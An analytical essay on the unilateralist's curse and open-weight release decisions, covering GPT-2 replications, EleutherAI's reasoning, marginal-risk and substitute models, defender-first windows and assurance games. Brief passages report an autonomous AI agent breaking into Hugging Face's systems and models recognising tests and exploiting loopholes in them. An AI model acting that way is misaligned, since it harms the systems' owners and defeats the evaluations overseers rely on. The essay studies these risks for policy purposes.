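At a correlation of 0.5, five groups are about as likely to produce a harmful release as three independent ones. At a correlation of 1, they are only as likely to do so as a single group. Anyone who applies the simple formula to the number of groups holding a model will therefore overestimate the danger.

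Correlation also makes consultation less useful as a remedy. If five groups with independent errors average their estimates, the chance of a harmful release falls to 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to about 10%, because averaging can't remove a mistake that everybody shares. One commenter under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay that criticises the idea, described a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from the same guru, so that what looks like a large majority is one person's opinion.

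The commenter worried that people concerned about the curse would discourage the independent thinking that makes agreement informative, and advised, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." For groups that each have a copy of the same model, this would mean testing it separately before comparing results, rather than starting from the developer's assessment.

The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. That may be roughly true of Leahy, the Brown students and OpenAI, who mostly disagreed about facts, such as whether a public model would help people detect machine-written text. It is less true of Google, which had a commercial interest in the replications. If goals differ, a group may publish a harmful AI model because it profits from doing so, and more careful reasoning about the common good won't stop it. Such a group also learns less from the others' restraint, since they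 may have withheld the AI model for purposes it doesn't share.

A more practical difficulty is that a developer may not know N. When Leahy set his release date in June, OpenAI had not yet announced how many groups had replicated GPT-2. A developer in his position who believed that only he and OpenAI had the model would have used a threshold of 0.54, less than half the 1.13 for five groups. Bostrom and colleagues concede in the endnotes to their 2013 paper that uncertainty about the number of agents, along with different priors and overlapping information, would require a far more complicated model. So it seems wrong for a developer to apply either figure. The calculation shows only that a developer should demand more evidence before publishing when more groups could have published and chose not to.

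Finally, the value of publication may depend on who publishes. Identical files do the same good or harm whoever uploads them, but replications differ, and Leahy's was far weaker than the Brown students'. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* adds that organisations with poor judgement are more likely to act alone and will probably also act less competently. A group that misjudged an AI model's risks might well publish it without useful tests or warnings, causing more damage than the basic model predicts.

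A different problem arises when each group trusts itself more than its rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level ability or better. If a developer believes its system would be safer than its rival's, greater fear of catastrophe makes it willing to move *earlier*. The article calls this a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that it doesn't matter who acts. Raising its threshold for acting would not obviously help such a developer, because it doubts that anyone else would hold back. The same thinking could lead a careful replicator to publish first for fear that a careless one would.

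### What people do in experiments

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people correct for the curse. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, while others were economic games for members of the public. Everyone who could force an outcome had the same goal but different information about whether the outcome would serve it.

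Participants usually forced the outcome too often. They tended to act when their own information only slightly favoured acting, even though others might know more. They also did not want sole responsibility for a bad result, so they sometimes declined to act even when acting looked desirable. The first tendency was generally stronger, but fear of responsibility reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

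In one of the games, people respond little to the size of the group. Baldava simulated this game in *Unilateralist* in July 2025. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses box B, in which case everybody gets box B. Each member receives a private hint and knows how likely it is to be right, from 51% to 100%. Baldava's formulas, fitted to the results of Lewis and colleagues, put the average person's threshold for choosing box B at about 76% in a group of three, which is almost exactly the best threshold. In a group of thirty, the average threshold is still below 77%, while the best one is about 95%.

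In the simulation, people's threshold is 4.4 percentage points higher for a prize of one dollar than for one cent. At the higher threshold, a group of three is slightly too cautious, but a group of thirty is still far too ready to act. If developers behave like these players, they may decide reasonably well when two or three laboratories can build a model, but much worse when dozens can. Unlike a researcher deciding whether to publish, however, the players have no reputation to gain from choosing box B.

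Juries provide further evidence, because a jury that must be unanimous lets any one member block a conviction. A juror who wants to get the verdict right should notice that his vote to convict matters only if all the others vote the same way, in which case they probably have evidence of guilt. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six faced an equivalent problem. Under the unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. Game theory roughly predicted how individuals voted, but it was less accurate about the groups' final decisions.

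*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, also found such voting, but generally less than the theory predicts. Participants in laboratory studies usually know exactly how reliable their information is, whereas nobody knows how reliable a judgement of a new model is. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) did not tell participants how reliable their information was, and found that people could still vote strategically. So ordinary people can reason about the cases in which their decision matters, at least when a voting rule makes those cases fairly obvious. A researcher working alone on a replication has no voting procedure to remind him that others are deciding too.

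### The historical objection

The world might be worse off if everyone had followed the principle of conformity in the past. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and admit that mavericks often started what people now regard as progress while most of their contemporaries opposed them. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the US war in Vietnam. Most officials with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so an imagined vote among those officials would have gone against leaking. The 2013 version also discusses Galileo's defence of the view that the Earth moves around the Sun, and calls it embarrassing that the principle apparently implies he should have obeyed the Church.

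Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the more numerous ones who failed. They add that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the American public. They also argue that even if acting alone has done more good than harm overall, that may be only because other pressures, such as deference to authority, were making people far too timid. Removing the curse while those pressures remain could then make things worse.

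The test this last reply offers is whether a field already discourages people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that modern science mostly does not, since scientists win honours for being original and first. Machine learning in 2019 fits that description well. Researchers customarily published their work, and the Brown students would have faced little disapproval from most colleagues for doing the same. In a government laboratory where people risk prison for disclosing a document, however, the curse may usefully offset that deterrent.

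*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* is much more sceptical of the principle. It argues that conformity, loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ideas still hold people back almost everywhere. It cites people who did good by acting alone, including Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. The essay grants that weapons technology needs special caution, but holds that people already understand those dangers and that altruists acting alone contribute little to them. It says anyone who opposes an action should argue from that action's specific harms.

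The examples of Schindler and Tubman do not fit the theory, because their opponents had very different values and the principle of conformity does not require anyone to defer to such people. Semmelweis is a better example, because his colleagues presumably also wanted their patients to live. The essay is right that the curse can't show that any particular release is harmful. A researcher needs evidence about the model for that, and the theory is relevant only to how much they should trust their own reading of that evidence.

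Commenters also questioned whether history is a good guide when mistakes are becoming harder to undo. One replied that every age could have said the same. Whether or not this is true of technology in general, a developer cannot recall published weights. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests that freedom to act alone can be beneficial when the possible damage is small and easy to reverse, but damage from open weights is not easy to reverse.

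Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but points out that society often corrects individual misjudgements later. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually send it forward despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Entrepreneurs should try ideas that most people think worthless, even though most will fail. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, which lack such safeguards, and he names future AI as an example of all three.

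He also thinks that small companies need to worry less than large ones, because regulators can more easily restrain small companies' products after release. This reasoning does not apply to open weights, because two students can distribute a file as widely as a large company can. If a regulator acts a month later, copies will already be on computers around the world.

### When one person can block a release

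The curse also works in reverse when a release needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic person then decides. In the table of remedies, requiring all five groups to agree almost eliminates harmful releases, but it also blocks a beneficial one 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat both cases as the same problem, and give the United Nations Security Council as an example of the reverse case, since any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. They apply the principle of conformity to people who block an action as well as to people who take it.

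A norm against unilateral release could create such a veto by accident. If researchers thought that nobody should publish while any colleague objected, one overcautious colleague could hold up a useful model indefinitely. The same could happen on a review panel if any member could reject a release. The same remedies work here. A panel can take a majority vote, and a lone objector can ask why everyone else who examined the model thought it safe.

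There is some reason to accept more mistaken delays than mistaken releases, because a group that has withheld a model can still publish it later, though the delay does some harm while it lasts. Bostrom and colleagues also warned in 2013 that already powerful groups may use better coordination for bad ends. They imagined mafia bosses whose cartel survives only because none of them breaks ranks. Similarly, if a few companies agreed to keep their models closed, they might be protecting the public or their profits, and outsiders could find it hard to tell which.

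## What one more release changes

A researcher can accept the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse and still think his own decision hardly matters. If somebody else will publish an equivalent model within a few months, releasing his own only makes that capability available a few months earlier, however dangerous it is. A *substitute* is another model or route that gives a user roughly the capability a developer has withheld. The expectation that substitutes will arrive anyway is probably the strongest argument for unilateral release. The Brown students relied on this argument in 2019. Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2 that summer, but two years later he was using the same argument to defend the release of much better models.

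### EleutherAI's case for copying GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2, but withheld the weights and sold access through an interface. Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI that July as an online chat group for people who wanted to rebuild GPT-3 in the open. The group released two smaller models, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, in 2021. InfoQ (2021) reported that Leahy answered concerns about misuse in a post on the group's blog.

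In that post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021), Leahy argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done the moment OpenAI published its paper. "The only secret was that it was possible," he wrote, and he argued that anyone with enough money could now scale up the same simple design. He said OpenAI itself expected to stay at most about six months ahead of replications, and he listed six comparable projects, including Google's Switch Transformer and the Chinese models PanGu-α and Wudao 2.0. He also expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them.

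Leahy argued that a public model would do a lot of good in the meantime. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally, and some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 had existed for a year without causing a catastrophe, so he was confident that models of its size could not end the world. He wanted safety researchers to study these models before anyone built any that could.

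His last argument was that hiding language models would not make the public any harder to deceive, because they were only the newest tool for spreading falsehoods. He called them a "Photoshop for text", much as Zhang had in 2019. He also suspected large companies of security theatre, since it cost them almost nothing to put a model behind a paid interface and say they had made the world safer, while cheap troll farms carried on as before.

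However, Leahy said EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might do. This exception follows from the rest of his case, since nobody else would have a substitute and no earlier model would have shown that a model of that size was safe.

Leahy gave no calculation for either of his 99% figures. His case depends mostly on the assumption that a few actors do nearly all the harm, because those actors could presumably build or buy a substitute. If thousands of petty fraudsters do a large share of the harm, a public model matters much more, because few of them could have trained their own.

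Later events support him on well-funded actors but not on everyone else. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) described a field in which people trained large language models and wrote papers about them but did not release them. The paper's own model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. When EleutherAI released it in early 2022, nearly two years after the GPT-3 paper, the group believed it was the largest model of its type with public weights. It correctly predicted the last word of 72% of LAMBADA's passages, against 75% for GPT-3, but answered only 26% of a set of trivia questions correctly, against 41%. Large companies had obtained substitutes for GPT-3 fairly quickly, but a student or a small-time spammer had to wait for EleutherAI's release to get a partial one.

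A releaser who says his model will help people without access can't also say that everybody already has access. He has to show that the people who gain access will mostly do good with it. Black and colleagues addressed this more directly than Leahy had. They thought that companies and governments able to train such models were far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. They expected the release to help ethics and safety researchers a lot, and to do little for the laboratories pushing hardest for more capable models, which already had better ones. Most ethics and safety researchers worked outside those laboratories, and the paper cites seven studies that earlier public models had made possible. They added that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release".

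If Leahy was right that the GPT-3 paper did most of the damage, cautious developers were also withholding the wrong thing. OpenAI kept the model's weights private but published the result from which every rich competitor could learn what to build.

### Added risk, and what to compare it with

The risk added by one more release is usually called *marginal risk*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the extent to which a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains how to assess it. An assessor has to account for existing defences, such as email filters that catch phishing messages whether a person or a program wrote them, and for new ones. The assessor also has to choose a baseline, because publishing the weights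 may add little risk compared with models that are already public, but more compared with offering the same model through a monitored interface.

Existing defences are clearly inadequate in some cases. Kapoor and colleagues cite people who fine-tune open image models to make sexual pictures of specific individuals, and warn that AI-generated images of child abuse may overwhelm the police.

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model that only repeats cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, but most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available. OpenAI made such a comparison before releasing gpt-oss, its first open weights since GPT-2. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that the release could add some new biological risk, even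 though open models with strong results on biological tests already existed. OpenAI still released gpt-oss in August 2025.

Even accurate comparisons can mislead a field if every developer compares his model only with the one before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up. Suppose each new public model raises the risk by 5% over the previous level. Each developer can truthfully call his contribution small, but after 20 releases the risk is about 2.7 times its original level.

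Substitutes also arrive faster than they did in 2021, at least for some skills. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models on cyber attack tasks, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This makes it harder to dismiss a replicator who expects an equivalent model within half a year. But the gap measures only how long it takes somebody to publish a comparable model, and an attacker or hospital may need much longer to put it to use. For example, when the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended running the model on at least 64 specialised chips.

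### Whom withholding delays

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the knowledge anyway or if they can't understand or apply it. Publication helps them most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to use a result but not to produce it. Defenders gain only if a good countermeasure exists and they have the resources to develop it and get people to adopt it.

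These conditions often favour disclosure in computer security, because a software company that learns of a flaw can usually fix it and send the fix to its users. Shevlane and Dafoe caution AI researchers against assuming the same of their work, since no update can make the public immune to persuasive fake text.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models part of this reasoning mathematically. He divides the people affected into three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and defenders, such as the many people who maintain software. While a developer withholds an AI model, adversaries and defenders look for substitutes. They may build their own, steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a competitor's release.

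In the model, each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding a substitute. The yearly rate is S for adversaries and D for defenders, so their average waits are 1/S and 1/D years. The chance that an adversary is still waiting after t years is e^(−St). If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for S and 0.70 for D, so adversaries wait just over a year on average and defenders about 17 months.

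To compare the groups over the long run, Commey counts the time that each spends with a substitute and gives later years less weight, using a discount rate r. For adversaries the expected total is

S / (r(S + r))

and for defenders it is the same expression with D in place of S. The expression increases with the rate, so under withholding adversaries spend more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when S is greater than D. At his starting values, with r at 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90. Adversaries still get the capability later than they would have if the developer had published the weights, but they gain an advantage over the defenders.

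In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to Commey, they first tried commercial models through APIs, but these refused requests that contained real attack code. They finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model that they ran on their own machines. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to one of its internal research models, so the attacker had a strong model that the public could not obtain. Commey notes that the case doesn't show that publishing this model would have prevented anything.

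If the release is equally useful to everyone, publishing immediately raises the chance of having the capability at time t by e^(−St) for adversaries and e^(−Dt) for defenders. After one year, at Commey's starting values, the increase is 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. It is nearly 100 for opportunistic attackers, who find almost no substitutes by themselves. Leahy focuses on adversaries and defenders and assumes that opportunistic attackers do little damage.

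But a release can easily add more to the adversaries' chance than to the defenders'. If S is 0.2 and D is 1.5, it adds about 3.7 times as much. If the capability is five times as useful for attack as for defence, adversaries can gain more from a release even when they find substitutes four times as fast as defenders do.

Commey then compares four policies for the developer: keep the model behind a controlled interface, publish it at once with safeguards, publish it at once with minimal restrictions, or give it only to selected defenders before a wider release (a *defender-first window*). Skilled users can remove the safeguards from open weights, but many casual users won't bother. Commey adds up the benefits of access, subtracts the harm from attacks, and subtracts a one-time penalty for open weights because nobody can recall them.

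He tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and recorded which policy came out best. The table also gives the results for wider ranges of the same inputs.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best, main ranges | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
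| Immediate open weights, minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Each share is the fraction of input combinations in which a policy is best, not the probability that the policy is right. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate how the inputs trade off against each other, and did not estimate them from data. With narrower ranges, controlled access is best in only 7.7% of combinations, so an analyst who is less sure of the inputs and widens the ranges can roughly quadruple its share. Many of the results are also close. The defender-first window is best in 642 combinations, but its lead is negligible in 118 of them.

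The changes in these shares are more informative than the shares themselves. Controlled access falls from 25% of wins in the quarter of cases where adversaries' substitution rates are slowest to 13% where they are fastest. It rises from 2.5% in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse to 38% in the quarter with the most. In this model, at least, a replicator who has shown only that serious adversaries will soon have a substitute has left out a more important factor, the level of opportunistic misuse.

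The replicator's case is stronger if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, because withholding then does nothing to stop that state and may leave its targets without a useful tool. Someone still has to estimate the extra opportunistic misuse, because Commey's condition for publishing with safeguards is that the yearly gains from defence and other uses, minus the harm from that misuse, exceed the discount rate multiplied by the one-time loss from irreversibility.

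### Giving defenders a head start

A defender-first window works only if defenders finish deploying some protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Commey lets defenders complete this work at a rate M per year. For a window of W years, the probability of success is

P = M / (M + S) × (1 − e^(−(M + S)W))

The fraction M / (M + S) is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit, and the term in brackets is the chance that somebody wins it before the window closes.

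In his worked case, M is 0.5, so defenders need two years on average to deploy protection, and S is 4, so adversaries find a substitute in three months. A one-year window then succeeds about 11% of the time, and an endless one would do only slightly better, at one in nine. Doubling the speed of deployment would raise the one-year figure to about 20%. At Commey's starting values, where defenders need about five months and adversaries a little over a year, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. A developer that announces a long delay has therefore shown very little unless it also shows how fast defenders are using that time.

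Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, studied the same policy using a game between a laboratory, a defender and an adversary. The laboratory moves first and decides how many weeks the defender will have its new model before the adversary gets it. The defender and the adversary then race over software flaws. The adversary has to either find a flaw and write working attack code, or work backwards from the defender's published repair. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a repair, which users take about nine weeks to install everywhere. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model.

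Nobody has measured these probabilities, so Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 simulate a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, to estimate them from published test results. The panel estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 14% chance per week of writing working attack code. The estimate was 26% for the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners first. The average time for a step is one divided by its probability, which gives the following times for a single flaw.

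| Who has the stronger model | Weeks until the adversary can attack | Weeks until the defender ships a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only the defender | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving the model to both sides speeds both up but helps the adversary more, because the adversary has fewer steps to complete. On average, the repair comes first only when the defender alone has the model. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o, a much older model, to Mythos Preview made attacks about a quarter more frequent and left the defender hardly better off.

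For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the best defender-first window was about 24 weeks, which reduced attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release. Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation for four successive pairs of models, varying the panel's estimates at random. A defender-first window was the best choice in 80% to 95% of these trials.

That range understates the uncertainty. It covers the panel's uncertainty about the probabilities, but one AI model played all five experts, so they may well share its mistakes. Landolt and colleagues also had no public data on what a delay costs a laboratory, so they chose a value, and they acknowledge that the length of the window depends on it. Their result is better evidence for giving defenders access first than for any particular number of days.

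More importantly for replication, the adversary in this game, unlike Commey's, can't obtain the new model until the laboratory's window ends. If adversaries needed 168 days on average to find a substitute, near the middle of the gap AISI measured, they would have about a 63% chance of finding one before a 168-day window closed. A replicator who published an equivalent model in week six would end the head start about four weeks before the defender in the table could ship its first repair.

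### The value of waiting

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open weights as having "no undo button", whereas a developer that withholds a model can still publish it later. A company that runs a model for its users can watch for misuse, cut off an account or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this with copies that people have downloaded. Commey represents this difference as a fixed cost of publishing. But the developer in his analysis commits to a policy at the start, so the calculation leaves out the main benefit of waiting, which is that the developer may learn something that changes the decision.

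Suppose a replicator thinks his model has an 80% chance of doing the world 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 2 units on average, so it looks like a good idea. He could instead test the model for three months, which would reduce the benefit by one unit if the model turned out to be good. The table assumes that the tests give the right answer and that he follows it.

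| Choice | Value if the model is beneficial (80%) | Value if it is harmful (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Test for three months, then decide | 9 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Test, but somebody else publishes first | 9 | −30 | 1.2 |

Waiting is worth more than three times as much as publishing, even though the replicator already believed that the model was probably good. If the tests were right only 80% of the time, waiting would still be worth about 4.6 units. If the tests were uninformative, he would lose 0.8 units by delaying.

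The substitute argument applies to the bottom row of the table. If somebody else publishes before the tests are finished, the replicator has lost a little benefit by waiting and prevented no harm. But this outcome has to be very likely, not just possible, before it makes sense to publish now. With perfect tests, waiting is better unless the chance that somebody else publishes first exceeds about 87%. With tests that are right 80% of the time, the threshold is about 76%.

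Solaiman and colleagues describe OpenAI using the nine months of its staged release of GPT-2 roughly like this. A delay is worth much less if nobody runs tests or the tests are poor. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that leading models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests. Later fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, so a developer who tests only the version it plans to publish may learn little about the versions people will use.

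Time without a disaster is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Leahy took some comfort from GPT-3's first year, and for models of that size he was right. But *Beyond the Binary* argues that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far should not count as proof of safety, because hardly anyone tracks dangerous capabilities before release.

### When every replicator expects another to publish

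Whether a replicator reaches the 87% threshold depends on what he believes other people will do, and they may be making the same calculation about him. Suppose five groups have rebuilt the same model and face the choices in the table, with perfect tests. If each group thinks that every other group has a 10% chance of publishing within three months, it puts the chance that at least one of them will publish at 34%, so all five wait. If each group instead puts every other group's chance at 40%, the chance that at least one of them will publish is 87%, just over the threshold. All five then publish at once, and their belief that the model was about to become public turns out to be correct.

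The model, its benefits, its possible harm and the groups' motives are the same in both cases. Only the groups' expectations differ, and in each case the result seems to confirm them. A replicator who announces that release is inevitable also pushes the others towards the second outcome, because he has told them what he is likely to do. A group that tells the others it is waiting gives them a reason to wait too.

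From August 2019, the people replicating GPT-2 could see that most groups with copies were withholding them. It was a mistake to infer from the ease of replication that a release was imminent, because fewer people were willing to publish the model than were able to.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject "someone else will publish" as a general excuse for this reason. They suggest that a researcher ask what decision he would want across the whole field, rather than treat everyone else's choice as fixed. The advice has limits, because some developers will publish whatever he does. If a company has announced a date for releasing equivalent weights and usually keeps its promises, a replicator can't stop it by holding back, and his estimate of 90% or more may be sound. But he should be able to name the company and explain why it would publish even if he didn't.

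This is hard to do in Leahy's case. He told VentureBeat that convincing digital content would inevitably keep getting cheaper "whether we release a model or not". The companies on his list did have comparable models, but as Black and colleagues wrote a year later, groups that trained large models generally did not release them, so EleutherAI was the group that made one available to people who could not train their own.

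## Why respect a delay for a model that is probably harmless

Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2 in 2019 because he had come to think that researchers should respect one another's delays even for harmless models, so that the habit exists when a dangerous one appears. This *precedent argument* does not depend on what the model can do or on whether substitutes exist. When he defended releasing models in 2021, by contrast, he argued mainly that other people would soon have equivalents. A replicator who was certain that his model was harmless would have no reason to spend three months testing it, but the precedent argument would still give him a reason to wait if the original developer had asked for time.

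### The argument and its premises

In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, Leahy wrote that somebody will eventually create something truly dangerous, and that researchers need accepted safety norms before then. Careers and market share can depend on publishing first, so a researcher who stops to check a model risks being overtaken and mocked. Leahy wanted delays for extra evaluation to become normal. He asked colleagues not to penalise people for safety concerns "even if they ultimately turn out to be wrong", because he expected a race to the bottom on safety otherwise.

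The argument needs five premises:

1. Somebody will eventually build a model whose release would do great harm, and withholding it for a while would prevent some of that harm.
2. Researchers will not manage to agree on restraint at that moment unless they have practised it on easier cases.
3. Researchers delay less often if colleagues ridicule them or publish first.
4. If researchers respect delays for harmless models now, they are more likely to respect a delay for the dangerous one.
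5. The harm this prevents is greater than everything people lose through the harmless delays.

People certainly ridiculed OpenAI's approach in 2019, and Clark (2024) still remembered it in *Import AI 375* as extremely unpopular. It is harder to show that ridicule discourages delay, since OpenAI continued its staged release anyway. There is even less evidence that harmless delays change later behaviour, and most of the objections are to this claim.

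Zelikman had made a similar argument before Leahy, proposing in The Gradient that researchers practise on a model with limited stakes. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls that in 2019 Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release might be useful as a precedent, though not particularly useful in itself because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate. Zhang also worried about precedent, fearing in The Gradient that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy.

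### Two laboratories with the same dangerous model

A small game shows why past behaviour could matter. Suppose laboratories A and B have each built the same dangerous model, and each must decide whether to release it without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
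| A releases | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both laboratories do best if both wait. A laboratory that releases alone gets the attention but also suffers the damage, for a payoff of 3. The one that waited suffers the same damage without the attention and gets 1.

Let p be the probability A assigns to B waiting. Waiting is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A, and releasing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so waiting is better when p is above 50%. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, because each player is willing to cooperate if it is sufficiently assured that the other will. Joint restraint and joint release are both stable, and the laboratories' expectations determine which one they end up with. Before a dangerous model exists, A can base its expectations on how B has treated harmless ones.

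With more laboratories, each needs to be more confident that any given other will wait. Suppose there are five, and a single release removes the benefit of the others' waiting. A should then wait only if there is at least a 50% chance that all four others will wait. If those four decide independently and are equally likely to wait, each must be at least about 84% likely to do so. With ten laboratories, the figure is about 93%.

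If releasing alone also brings a prize b, such as customers or funding, the lone releaser gets 3 + b. The confidence A needs that B will wait then rises to 1/(2 − b), which is 67% for a prize of 0.5 and 83% for a prize of 0.8. If the prize is greater than 1, releasing alone is worth more than the 4 that A gets from joint restraint, so A does better by releasing whether or not B waits. The same is true of B, so both release and get 2 each when they could have had 4. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust no longer helps, because a laboratory does better by releasing even when it is sure its rival will wait.

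Ridicule has a similar effect. If every laboratory that waits loses r in reputation, the required confidence is (1 + r)/2. A loss of half a unit raises it to 75%, and a loss of one unit removes any reason to wait. This supports Leahy's request that colleagues stop punishing mistaken caution, because in this game such punishment can end restraint between two laboratories that both prefer it.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the same danger among companies. If one company spends less on safety to move faster, its rivals have a reason to do the same, until even the winner barely gains. The paper lists five factors that make cooperation more likely, each of which corresponds to something in the game. Each example below changes one number in the original table for both laboratories.

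| Factor | What it changes | Example | Confidence needed before waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The estimate that the other will wait | From 40% to 60% | 50%, which the estimate now exceeds |
| Shared upside | The value of both waiting | From 4 to 5 | 33% |
| Low exposure | The value of waiting alone | From 1 to 1.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | The value of releasing alone | From 3 to 2 | 33% |
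| Shared downside | The value of both releasing | From 2 to 1.5 | 33% |

A precedent helps mainly by building trust. Changing the other factors takes different measures, such as protecting the funding of a laboratory that waits alone. With these payoffs, half a unit of such protection has the same effect as adding a whole unit to the value of joint restraint.

Askell and colleagues also give a reason to think the advantage of being first may be small. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think late entrants often do better. Askell and colleagues add that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. A laboratory that sees its rivals this way will expect them to release, and may therefore release first.

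### How many harmless delays are worth it

The last premise is a matter of arithmetic. Let n be the number of harmless models that developers delay, and c the average cost of each delay. Let q be the amount by which this practice raises the chance of restraint when the dangerous model arrives, and L the loss that restraint would then avoid. The delays are worthwhile if

n · c < q · L

Suppose each delay does one unit of harm and restraint would avoid a loss of 1,000 units. Twenty delays do 20 units of harm, so they must raise the chance of restraint by more than 2 percentage points to be justified. If they raise it from 30% to 35%, the expected benefit is 50 units. The increase needed to justify the delays varies greatly with the number of delays, the harm each does, and the size of the loss.

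| Loss avoided, in units of one delay's cost | 5 delays | 20 delays | 100 delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 20 points | 100 points |
| 1,000 | 0.5 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 0.05 points | 0.2 points | 1 point |

With a large enough L, almost any number of delays can be justified, so the estimate needs defending. It should include only the harm that a delay would prevent. If an equivalent model will be public in six months anyway, restraint avoids only six months of damage, plus whatever defenders can prevent with the extra time. L should also allow for the possibility that no sufficiently dangerous model ever appears. If there is only a 10% chance that one appears and that delaying it would help, a loss of 1,000 units counts as 100. Twenty delays must then raise the chance of restraint by 20 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is a lot to expect from practice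 on harmless models.

The harm done by a delay depends on its length and on who is waiting. The public lost little while OpenAI held back the largest GPT-2 for nine months, since researchers could study the smaller versions. A similar delay for a model that hospitals need could lead to deaths. Crootof warned that a strong precautionary principle can become paralysing, because nobody can predict every misuse or undo a release. In the formula, this happens when n grows without limit. If every new model might be dangerous and every delay sets an example, developers never reach a model they may publish without delay.

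A single replicator contributes only part of q. If the loss is 1,000 units, his delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of later restraint by more than a tenth of a percentage point. An early, famous case could plausibly do that, because people remember and cite it. The twentieth student to withhold a copy of a forgotten model probably wouldn't have that much effect.

### False alarms and the verdicts on GPT-2

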